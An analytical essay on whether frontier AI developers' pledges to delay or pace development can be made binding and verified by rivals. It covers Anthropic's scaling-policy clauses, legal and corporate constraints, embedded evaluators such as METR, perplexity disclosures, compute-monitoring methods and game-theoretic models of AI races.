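| Anthropic is in the lead | It has a "highly capable" model, or will imminently have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
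| Competitors are careful | It has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make such an argument | To delay as needed until its own protection is at least as good as theirs, as far as it can tell |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | It has strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement on its own and would cost it about the same or less | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

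Both promises to delay depend on the term "highly capable", which Anthropic has redefined. In version 3.0, it described a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Under version 3.4, Anthropic reaches the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also reaches the threshold if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, provided that automated research plausibly explains much of the increase and further acceleration seems likely. Doubling is a demanding standard because progress compounds. If a normal year multiplies a model's effective computing power by 9, a doubled year multiplies it by 81.

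Anthropic clarified the threshold in April and again in July, both times choosing the reading that is harder to meet. In April it specified that progress must double, which takes more than doubling researchers' productivity. In July it ruled out the case in which AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it by as much. The company had good arguments for both readings, and it admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". But a rival would notice that Anthropic defines the terms that trigger its own promise.

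This became a practical matter in November, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared successive versions of the company's filing. On 2 November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it told them that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Between the two filings, it had published an assessment of its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement of the change.

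Outside experts could not settle the question either. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by mid-July. Zinner reports that METR used the company's private figures to calculate that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations, however, leaned towards thinking that the company had not yet crossed the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, took METR's findings to mean that it had. Nobody can measure the speed of AI progress to within two per cent, so a promise that depends on such a number leaves plenty of room for argument.

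Even if Anthropic is about to have a highly capable model, Appendix A probably does not require it to delay. The leading American companies are so close together that Anthropic could hardly claim clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The promise about careful competitors applies only if all of them are careful, so a single reckless company releases Anthropic from it. Appendix A therefore does not cover the case in which several companies are close together and at least one takes few precautions. Restraint would matter most in that case, which many people would say is the present situation.

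The promises also give rivals little reason to slow down. Anthropic's duty to delay as leader ends when a competitor catches up, so the competitor cannot exploit it for long. If a competitor slows down, Anthropic leads for longer and the duty lasts longer too, but Anthropic may still go at full speed once it has a strong safety argument.

### Competitor clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Other developers also have policies that take rivals' actions into account. OpenAI's 2018 Charter makes the most generous promise of this kind, known as "stop and assist". OpenAI feared that the last stage of the race to artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, would leave no time for safety. It promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any project that shared its values, cared about safety and came close to building such a system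 before OpenAI did. The Charter gives a typical trigger, which is that the project has a better-than-even chance of success within two years, and leaves the details to case-by-case agreements.

OpenAI's promise to help a rival is an extreme case of time inconsistency, because it requires no sacrifice until the rival is close to winning and then requires OpenAI to give up nearly everything. OpenAI also decides for itself whether a rival's values are good enough and how close the rival is. A competitor would therefore be unwise to plan on receiving the help.

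Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in an area if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities in that area and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions prevent an immediate drop to the level of the least careful developer, but they still allow a gradual decline. Each company with such a clause could settle a little above the one below it, so the least careful developer would roughly determine where they all ended up.

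Google DeepMind argued in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that some protections do society much less good unless every relevant developer adopts them. It therefore treats these protections as recommendations for the whole industry, and its own adoption of the framework may depend on whether others do something similar. Anthropic reached nearly the same position a year later in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

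Almost all these clauses are about safeguards, and none requires a developer to slow down because a rival has. If a company holds back in the hope that its competitors will too, they can ignore it without breaking any written commitment.

### Ways to bind a company more tightly

**Statute.** California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, makes part of a company's own policy enforceable. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue that trains models with more than 10^26 computing operations must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Only the state's attorney general can sue over a breach, for up to $1 million per violation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. The publicity from a lawsuit would probably do more harm to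 a company than the fine.

SB 53 lets the developer decide most of what its framework contains. A developer that put a promise to pause in its framework would break the law by ignoring the promise, but could lawfully remove it by publishing the revised framework and the reasons for the change within 30 days. Anthropic addresses the law's requirements in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so breaking a promise that appears only in the RSP might not violate this part of the law. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, which could cover a company that announced a pause for safety but secretly kept training.

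A law that directly required slower development would bind companies much more tightly, because they could not change it on their own. In November, Amodei asked for such federal legislation, including speed limits on AI that improves itself. But legislators can repeal such a law, and Congress can override one passed by a state.

A developer could sign a contract to hold back, perhaps with a customer or a foundation. Normally only the other party could enforce it, and the two could cancel it by agreement, so the choice of partner matters as much as the wording. Courts usually award money for a broken contract rather than order a company to perform it, and the loss from a pause that did not happen would be very hard to prove. The parties could agree on a sum in advance, but American courts refuse to enforce a penalty far larger than any reasonable estimate of the loss. If two competitors agreed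 to slow down, each would at least want the other to keep the agreement, but it might break antitrust law.

Existing contracts mostly discourage restraint. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing. It could use those machines to serve customers during a pause, but it has to keep earning enough to pay for them, which makes a long pause more expensive and a promise of one harder to believe.

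None of the promises described here is backed by a deposit that the developer would forfeit if it broke the promise, like the escrow that Patell and Guest proposed for governments. Anthropic could afford a substantial deposit. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion, and $10 billion would be less than 8% of that. Whoever held the money would enforce the promise, but would need someone to judge whether the developer had held back. The arrangement would fail if the developer could withdraw the money early, or if the recipient of a forfeited deposit could return it as a favour. A recipient that disliked the developer, such as a competitor, would be the least likely to return it.

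**Boards and charters.** A company can also put a promise under the control of people who don't profit from breaking it. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, describes the company's arrangements. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors. The founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, and Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust.

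Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty to balance interests, so a rival or a worried member of the public would have to buy shares first. In a listed company, they would need at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. The duty is also so general that directors could defend either pausing or not pausing. A specific clause in Anthropic's charter, such as a ban on training above a certain level without the trust's consent, would bind the company more firmly than the RSP, because amending a charter requires the approval of shareholders as well as the board. Anthropic's promises about competitors are only in the RSP. Staff can report breaches of that policy anonymously, and about once a year an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but neither staff nor the reviewer can order a pause.

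Formal authority may also fail when someone uses it. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within a week, after most of the staff threatened to leave. *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) advised investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would hold if the company missed a revenue target. Anthropic's trustees have no money at stake, but the founders and employees who could overrule them do.

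**Statements to investors.** Investors can sue a company over a materially false statement in a filing, and the Securities and Exchange Commission can also take action. The State of AI observed that Anthropic could once talk about existential risk with little risk to itself, and even to its commercial advantage, but now does so under legal liability. This makes its reports of what it has already done more believable. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed pretraining a new model for more than a month to improve its defences against theft of the weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). This is probably the delay Amodei announced at the end of November, and the company would have taken a serious legal risk by inventing it.

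Securities law does much less to hold a company to its plans, because a company that honestly changes its mind can disclose the change. Anthropic filed three versions of its prospectus in the 15 days to 10 November. Investors are also unlikely to sue a company for training a profitable model too soon. They are more likely to object if it holds back without warning. Anthropic did warn them that safety measures might slow its progress against competitors and affect its revenue, which protects its freedom to hold back but does not oblige it to do so. According to Mowshowitz, the company also told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it achieved recursive self-improvement, and that it would not pace the frontier alone.

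## What outsiders can check

Anthropic disclosed its delay in a prospectus, where misleading investors carries legal penalties, so rivals can be fairly sure that a training run is starting late. They can't tell from the prospectus whether the late start slowed the company down, because outsiders can see hardly anything of what Anthropic had planned for November or what its machines did instead.

### What each form of restraint looks like from outside

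| Form of restraint | What anyone can see | What only insiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Not training a more capable model | New models stop appearing, perhaps months later | Whether a training run is under way |
| Training it later | An announcement, and eventually a release date | The original schedule, and what the chips did in the meantime |
| Capping the computing power for research | The rough size of large data centres | How the developer divides its chips between customers, safety and capabilities |
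| Waiting before internal use | Nothing | When staff first used the model, and for what |
| Withholding release | Customers can't get the model | How heavily staff use it |
| Keeping methods secret | Fewer published papers | Whether the research itself has slowed |

Every competitor can see when a model is released and test it that day. But a developer may hold back a finished model for months, so it can keep releasing models while it pauses training, or release nothing while it trains as fast as it can.

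Large data centres are hard to hide. They can use as much electricity as a small city, and their cooling equipment is visible in satellite photographs, which analysts can use to estimate how many chips a site holds. Analysts can't tell from the photographs what the chips are doing, because a building used to train a new model looks much like one used to answer customers' questions. Developers also rent machines in other companies' buildings, so even the total number of chips a developer uses is uncertain.

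Internal use leaves no outward trace. If Anthropic's researchers broke the 14-day waiting period on the third day, outsiders would know only if an insider told them. This makes the restraint that acts most directly on recursive self-improvement one of the hardest to confirm.

### Telling a real delay from an ordinary gap

The best evidence about the six-week delay would date from before Anthropic decided on it, because a delay can only be measured against an earlier plan. If the company's October documents show a run scheduled for mid-November, with the data ready, the small test runs finished and the chips reserved, then Anthropic put off something it could have done. If the data was incomplete or the chips had not arrived, it gave up much less.

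A developer can easily prove to a suspicious rival that it didn't write the October documents in December if it publishes a *cryptographic hash* of its schedule each month. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a document. It doesn't reveal the contents, but anyone who later sees the document can recompute the hash and confirm that the text hasn't changed. The developer could still have written a false schedule, but it would have had to plan the deception months ahead.

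An inspector would next want the logs of the chips reserved for the run. If the chips were used during the six weeks for further training of an existing model, Anthropic lost time on its next generation but gained some on the current one. If they were used to serve customers or run safety experiments, the loss was closer to six weeks. The inspector would also have to follow the new run after January, since a company can make up lost time by using more chips or cutting its tests short.

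In the passage StanislavKrym quoted, Amodei said the delay was mainly meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. An inspector could check whether security had improved by January. An improvement would be good evidence that Anthropic had used the time as it said, though a company can improve its security without slowing down.

The main outside inspection of Anthropic came too early to settle any of this. METR's staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and the delay began in November. They had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but the company stopped that check before they had reached a conclusion. The check would have helped a rival judge Anthropic's restraint more than almost anything METR did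 publish.

One reader of StanislavKrym's post argued that a whistleblower would speak up if Anthropic were using the delay as cover for racing ahead. This is persuasive if the delay is an outright lie, because many engineers know whether a large pretraining run is going on. It is less persuasive if the delay is real but didn't set the company back, because few employees would know both the original plan and why it changed, and those who did might see nothing to report. California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers at frontier developers, but mainly those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, which leaves out many of the people who schedule training runs.

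### Inspectors inside the company

In September, Amodei proposed that every frontier developer admit *embedded evaluators*, outside inspectors with much the same access to staff and systems as an employee. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training process and finished models. Amodei considered this the key step in making any promise about pace verifiable, and he committed Anthropic to it without waiting for competitors.

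He cited banking as a precedent. American regulators keep examiners at the largest banks year-round. A bank must show them the records they ask for, and the regulator can order it to change its practices, but most of what the examiners find is confidential by law. Anthropic's evaluators can publish findings, but they can't compel the company to hand over records or change its practices. Gyges (2026) objected in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company can't revoke. That is a serious weakness if the aim is to stop Anthropic from doing something dangerous. A rival that only wants to know whether Anthropic has slowed down needs a truthful report more than an inspector with the power to give orders. But an evaluator that depends on the company for access has a reason to go easy on it. As Bot Mutiny noted, METR acknowledged that criticising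 redactions could affect its future access.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. It was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture. Six METR employees received company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A Japanese news article, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), described their access to tools and systems as almost equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors and reported that the company could not veto publication of their risk analysis.

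Anthropic made a real change when it gave up its veto. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under the older terms. They saw only Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have blocked their review altogether, though it removed nothing. Under the newer terms, Anthropic can still redact information that is not public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. METR was free to state its main conclusions and to list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, which included estimates of algorithmic progress.

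Readers must therefore decide how far to trust METR. Gyges points out that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with a few of them, which might disqualify an accountant from an audit. One member of the Anthropic team had declined a job offer from the company, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. The team was also small, equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, and held about fifteen interviews.

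The best evidence of METR's independence is that it published two findings that an evaluator controlled by Anthropic would be very unlikely to publish. In the month when Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public, METR reported that the company had been speeding up while its chief executive asked the industry to slow down. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report had understated the acceleration. METR takes donations but no payment from the companies, apart from free use of their models.

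**OpenAI's assessors.** Sam Altman also promised employee-like access in September. OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November. Their access is narrower than Altman suggested. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo's evaluators must involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list, and none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

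Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. According to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The confirmation requirement would make a pause harder to check, because the best evidence might be an engineer's remark that the pause had changed nothing. For this first phase, OpenAI has asked for work on alignment and safeguards, not on the pace of its development.

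An evaluator also needs something definite to check. Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, worried in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that people were discussing verification too soon, since companies do not yet make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. Claims about pace could be easier to check, but the figure of "at least six weeks" is measured from a schedule that the public has never seen.

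American competitors have some reason to believe what the evaluators report about each other. METR now works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, so each company can see how METR handles secrets and unwelcome findings. METR could also, in principle, confirm that both had slowed down.

A Chinese company or ministry has much less reason to trust METR. METR is based in Berkeley, California, and an official in Beijing could easily suppose that Washington would pressure it in a matter of national importance. Because of the redactions, the official would also have to take METR's judgement on trust. The official might well believe a METR report that Anthropic is accelerating, since that would hurt Anthropic, but doubt a report that it has paused. Chinese officials would find an inspector chosen by China more convincing. But Anthropic delayed its model partly to guard the weights against theft, so it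 is unlikely to give that inspector an employee's access to them.

### What OpenAI's perplexity figures reveal

OpenAI tried another approach on 22 November by publishing a measurement of its own progress. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports how well the company's models predict text. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, hoped that developers would adopt the measure as a common basis for pacing development.

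A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, called a *token*. Researchers calculate the model's *log-perplexity* by taking the natural logarithm of the probability it gave each token that actually came next, reversing the sign and averaging the results. If a model gave two successive tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, it would score 0.69 on the first and 1.39 on the second, for an average of 1.04. Lower scores are better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would score 0.

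*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%, and GPT-4 gave it 40%. A model that scored about 0.76 (47%) began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70.

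In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the log-perplexity scores of 13 models on a fixed set of test data taken from OpenAI's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

Pachocki conceded that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. Rivals can see from them that large gains in pretraining were available in 2026 and so are worth looking for. The figures also include a model that OpenAI has not released. A competitor that thought it was level with OpenAI could learn that it was behind and speed up, even though the disclosure was intended to support pacing.

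The figures are much less useful for judging whether a developer is holding back. At the recent rate, six weeks of progress amounts to about 0.018 on OpenAI's scale. With 13 models spread over four years, ordinary differences between successive models could hide a gap that small. Even if a curve flattened, a rival couldn't tell whether the developer had slowed down on purpose or run out of ideas.

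Perplexity also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same although OpenAI built them almost three years apart. Nearly all the company's progress in between came from later training and from teaching models to reason at length. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, analyzed models whose weights anyone can download and found that capability scores at a given perplexity rose about half as fast as those of the best such models overall (plausible range 35% to 75%). Ivanov doubts anyone can assume the same holds for the leading American companies, but if it does, even a complete freeze on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress.

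Comparing companies is even harder. Developers divide text into tokens differently, which changes the average, although they could correct for this by scoring per character. Rivals can't run their models on OpenAI's private code, and outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's measurements. Mowshowitz therefore asks other companies, starting with Anthropic, to publish at least the trend in their own scores. Embedded evaluators could then confirm that a company had used the same test each time.

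### Checking limits on computing power

Chips are easier to inspect than ideas because they are physical objects that draw power and give off heat. A leading chip of 2023 completes roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in practice. At that rate, a developer with 100,000 chips reaches SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations in about a month, while one with 5,000 needs 19 months. Anyone who wants to train a very large model quickly therefore needs a great many chips, which outsiders can often find.

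Outsiders would find it much harder to learn what the chips are used for. Under the AI Futures Project's proposed cap of 5%, a company with 100,000 chips could use 5,000 to make its models more capable. If it secretly used 10,000, the building would look the same from above. Monitoring the traffic between chips would help, since pretraining requires thousands of them to exchange data constantly and serving customers does not. Reinforcement learning is harder to tell apart from serving customers because the model spends much of its time generating attempts at tasks, which looks a lot like answering customers.

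*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a more exact check. Chips would occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights they were training, and the developer would keep a record of the data and settings for each run. An inspector would choose part of a run, repeat it on trusted machines and see whether the result matched the fingerprint. If a chip held a fingerprint that matched no declared run, the developer would have to explain it.

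*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out six largely independent ways to check compliance, so that a cheat who evaded one might still be caught by another. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for instance through whistleblower programmes. The paper concludes that states could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI, but that engineers had yet to build or seriously test many of the devices.

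| Method | What it could establish | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity records | Roughly how many chips a site can run | Usable now |
| Sales records and site visits | How many chips a company has | Usable if the company cooperates, but may miss smuggled chips |
| Interviews and whistleblowing | Whether staff know of hidden work | Usable now, where staff can speak safely |
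| Chips that certify what software they run | Whether a computation matches its description | Partly available, but not secure against an owner who can open the machine |
| Sealed devices that monitor cables or power | Whether chips are training or serving customers | Needs development and testing against determined cheats |

Even perfect versions of these devices would not detect everything rivals care about. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration. An inspector who checked only whether Anthropic's training runs were growing faster than before would have found nothing unusual in the year its progress doubled.

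### Inspections that give away secrets

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that states seldom agree to limit weapons, despite the high cost of arming, because an agreement needs enough inspection to reveal cheating but not so much that it makes the inspected state easier to attack. Often no level of inspection meets both conditions. After the Gulf War, Iraq's rulers had reason to fear that inspectors free to search anywhere for weapons would also help the United States find and attack the rulers themselves. Too little inspection makes cheating easy, as when the Soviet Union ran a vast biological weapons programme under a treaty that had no inspectors. Coe and Vaynman tested their argument on three arms races that together account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries.

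This problem is harder for AI developers because an inspector with access to a model's weights might leave with a copy, whereas one who learns where a missile is can't carry it away. Training methods are even easier to take, because an expert may only need to remember them. The logs that would best prove a slowdown also record what the developer tried and what worked, so a leak would help rivals move faster. Anthropic gave essentially this reason for its redactions. The leading company's restraint matters most, but it also has the most to lose from an inspection and therefore the strongest reason to limit inspectors' access.

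Embedded evaluators ease the problem because they see much and publish little, but they also give thieves another target. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key for using public AI models in March, and that others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data in May. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Its staff will have more information worth stealing after a few more months inside Anthropic and OpenAI.

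A developer can also choose a kind of restraint that needs less inspection, such as switching off a building full of chips. An inspector could confirm this with little more than the electricity meter, without learning how the company trains its models. Someone would also have to check the company's other suppliers, because it might rent replacement chips elsewhere. By contrast, an inspector has to understand a company's plans, code and results to confirm that it is training more slowly than it could. Leaving the chips idle would, however, cost far more than postponing one run and using the chips for other work. Anthropic chose a delay, which it could afford more easily but which outsiders can confirm only with much deeper access.

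## When a rival slows down in reply and when it speeds up

A competitor that was certain Anthropic had stopped training for six months would still have to decide whether to slow down too or use the time to take the lead. A more convincing signal therefore helps only if the rival would respond by slowing down, and it speeds up the race if the rival would try to take the lead.

### Three rivals and one signal

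Let *q* be the probability the rival assigns to the developer holding back. In each of the three games below, the rival gets 4 if both companies hold back and 0 if it holds back alone. The games differ only in what the rival gets by racing.

| Game | Rival races alone | Both race | Rival holds back when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance game | 3 | 2 | *q* is at least 2/3 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 2 | Never |
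| Game of chicken | 5 | −2 | *q* is at most 2/3 |

A rival that holds back gets 4 with probability *q* and otherwise nothing, so its expected payoff is 4*q* in every game. In the assurance game, its expected payoff from racing is 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + *q*. Holding back is at least as good as racing if 4*q* ≥ 2 + *q*, which means *q* must be at least 2/3.

Let *q* be the probability that the other developer holds back. In both games, holding back brings an expected payoff of 4*q*. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing brings 5*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + 3*q*, which is more than 4*q* for any probability *q*. In chicken, racing brings 5*q* − 2(1 − *q*), or 7*q* − 2, which is more than 4*q* only when *q* is above 2/3.

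If a signal raises *q* from 0.5 to 0.9, the assurance rival stops racing. It had expected 2.5 from racing and 2 from holding back, but now expects 2.9 from racing and 3.6 from holding back. The rival in the prisoner's dilemma races either way, and the signal only raises its expected payoff from 3.5 to 4.7. The chicken rival had been holding back because it expected only 1.5 from racing. Because it believes the signal, it now expects 4.3 from racing and 3.6 from holding back, so it starts to race.

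A company has assurance-game payoffs if it would rather share a slower and safer frontier than win alone, and races only because it fears being left behind. It is in a prisoner's dilemma if it would rather win alone and does not much mind a two-way race. It is playing chicken if it wants to win alone but dreads a two-way race more than losing. To restrain a rival that is playing chicken, a developer has to leave it believing that the chance of a race is at least one in three, rather than reassure it. With several competitors, one announcement could lead one of them to stop racing and another to start.

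### Fear of being left behind and fear of a two-way race

Economists call two firms' actions *strategic complements* if each firm wants to do more when the other does more, and *strategic substitutes* if each wants to do less. Price cuts are usually complements, because when one shop cuts its prices, its neighbour has reason to cut too. Output is often a substitute, because when one producer sells more, less demand is left for the others. Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer (1985), in *Multimarket Oligopoly*, showed that when a firm acts aggressively in one market, this difference determines whether its competitors' reactions in another market help or hurt it.

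In *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty*, a model by the economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström, a rival's response depends on which of two costs is larger. Applied to AI, the first cost, *d*, is what the rival loses if it holds back while the developer races. The second, *c*, is the extra cost to the rival of racing when the developer races too. If *a* is what the rival gains by racing against a developer that holds back, and *q* is the probability that the developer holds back, the rival's expected advantage from racing is *a* + (1 − *q*)(*d* − *c*).

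In all three games above, *d* is 4. In the assurance game, *a* is −1 and *c* is 1. In the prisoner's dilemma, *a* is 1 and *c* is 3, and in chicken, *a* is 1 and *c* is 7. A signal the rival believes makes racing less attractive if *d* is larger than *c*, and more attractive if *c* is larger. Even in the prisoner's dilemma, the advantage from racing falls from 2 to 1 as *q* goes from 0 to 1. A company that could only race or stop would still race, but one that could adjust its speed might slow down a little.

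In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (2020), Baliga and Sjöström found that a conflict has strategic complements, meaning that restraint by one side encourages restraint by the other, when the losses from fighting are small and the side that moves first gains a large advantage. Otherwise it has strategic substitutes, meaning that restraint by one side encourages aggression by the other. For AI, this implies that a rival worried mainly about falling behind should slow down in reply to restraint, while one worried mainly about the dangers of a two-way race may take advantage of it and speed up.

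How a rival responds depends on where it thinks the danger comes from. The chicken payoffs make sense if only a hurried, close race is dangerous. But many people who fear advanced AI think that a sufficiently capable model could be disastrous whoever builds it and however few competitors are left. A rival that came to believe this would value racing alone less. If its payoff for racing alone fell from 5 to 3, it would hold back at every *q* and need no signal. Convincing a rival with chicken payoffs that its own models are dangerous would therefore do more to slow it down than convincing it that the developer has paused.

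A developer also seldom knows which kind of rival it faces, and even a small chance that the rival will race regardless can start a race. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models two players who decide simultaneously whether to acquire weapons. Each almost certainly prefers that neither does, but would want weapons if it expected the other to get them. There is a small chance that a player will arm whatever happens, and under some conditions that chance makes an arms race certain.

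Fear that a rival will race can spread in steps. Suppose 5% of possible rivals would race regardless, and another 10% would hold back only if they were at least 96% sure the other side would too. Since at most 95% of rivals will hold back, that 10% races as well, which leaves at most 85%. Rivals that needed 90% certainty then race, and the next most cautious follow them. In the end, companies that wanted mutual restraint race for fear of a rival that would race regardless, even though only 5% of rivals are like that.

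Baliga and Sjöström also found that talking first can bring the chance of an arms race close to zero if committed racers are rare enough. Announcements therefore matter more in this case than when the speaker may well be an opportunist. But the result applies to AI only if nearly every company prefers mutual restraint to winning alone, which is a lot to assume of firms competing for one of the largest markets in history.

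*The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2012) models a conflict in which an outside extremist sends a public message to both sides. If actions are complements, a hawkish extremist can provoke both sides into acting more aggressively, but a dovish one can't influence them. If actions are substitutes, a dovish extremist's message makes one side more peaceful and the other more aggressive. By this reasoning, if two AI companies were in a game of chicken, a campaign that persuaded one to slow down could lead the other to speed up if it was watching.

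### How a lead changes effort

In these games the companies are equals, but in practice one of them is usually ahead. Economists who study patent races have found that the size of the lead affects how hard each competitor works.

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) models two firms that must each complete a fixed number of steps to make a discovery. In each period, a firm can rest, take one step, or take two steps at more than double the cost. It learns what the other firm did only after the period ends. If the firms are level and not too far from the finish, both take two steps a period, because a one-step lead is worth the extra cost. A firm that is one step behind sometimes takes two steps and sometimes quits, so the leader must sometimes take two steps as well. A firm that is two or more steps behind gives up, because the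 leader would notice it catching up and respond before it drew level. The leader then slows to one step a period.

A pause can reverse this. Suppose the prize is worth 30, one step costs 1 and two steps in the same period cost 4. The leader has four steps to go and the follower, with six, has given up. The leader will finish in four periods with a profit of 26.

Now suppose the leader announces that it will rest for one period, and the follower believes it. The follower pays 4 for two steps and catches up. Both firms then take two steps in each of the next two periods, each paying 8 in total for an even chance of winning 30, so each expects a profit of 7 from that point. The follower expects to gain 3 overall by catching up, while the leader's expected profit falls from 26 to 7. Because of the pause, the discovery also arrives after three periods instead of four.

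Christopher Harris and John Vickers found a similar pattern in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), where effort makes progress more likely but doesn't guarantee it. The leader tries harder than the follower, and both try harder as the gap narrows.

A follower gives up only if it expects to earn little without winning and has no way to jump ahead. Neither condition seems to hold in AI. A company with the second-best model can still sell it, and Chinese developers have kept going despite trailing by six to twelve months. Fudenberg and colleagues also found that a follower may stay in the race if discovery happens in stages and it could get lucky in one, as an AI company might with a new training method. It may also stay in if the leader sees its progress only after a delay.

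A pause can't draw the leading American companies back into the race, because they never gave up. They are a few months apart at most and already seem to be working about as hard as they can. The patent models give more reason to worry about companies further back that were thinking of leaving the frontier, since one of these might change its plans if the leaders announced that they would wait.

In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often. They also responded to their opponent's earlier choices, so unsafe choices by one encouraged unsafe choices by the other. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game of this kind by Domingos and Han, which lasts at least five rounds and nine on average. Unsafe development earns more in every round, but each unsafe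 choice raises the chance that the company loses everything at the end.

Both findings support restraint by the leader, because it narrows the gap that tempts the follower to take risks and sets an example of care. But players in that game risk only their own winnings, while a company that cuts corners also endangers other people, so it may have less reason to stop once it has caught up.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) modelled two states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence or continue with a 15% risk of a disaster, which they assume would harm everyone. When the states are nearly level and value winning more than they fear disaster, both race. If they fear disaster somewhat more, they face an assurance game, in which each prefers to pause only if the other does. If they fear it enough, both pause without needing to trust each other.

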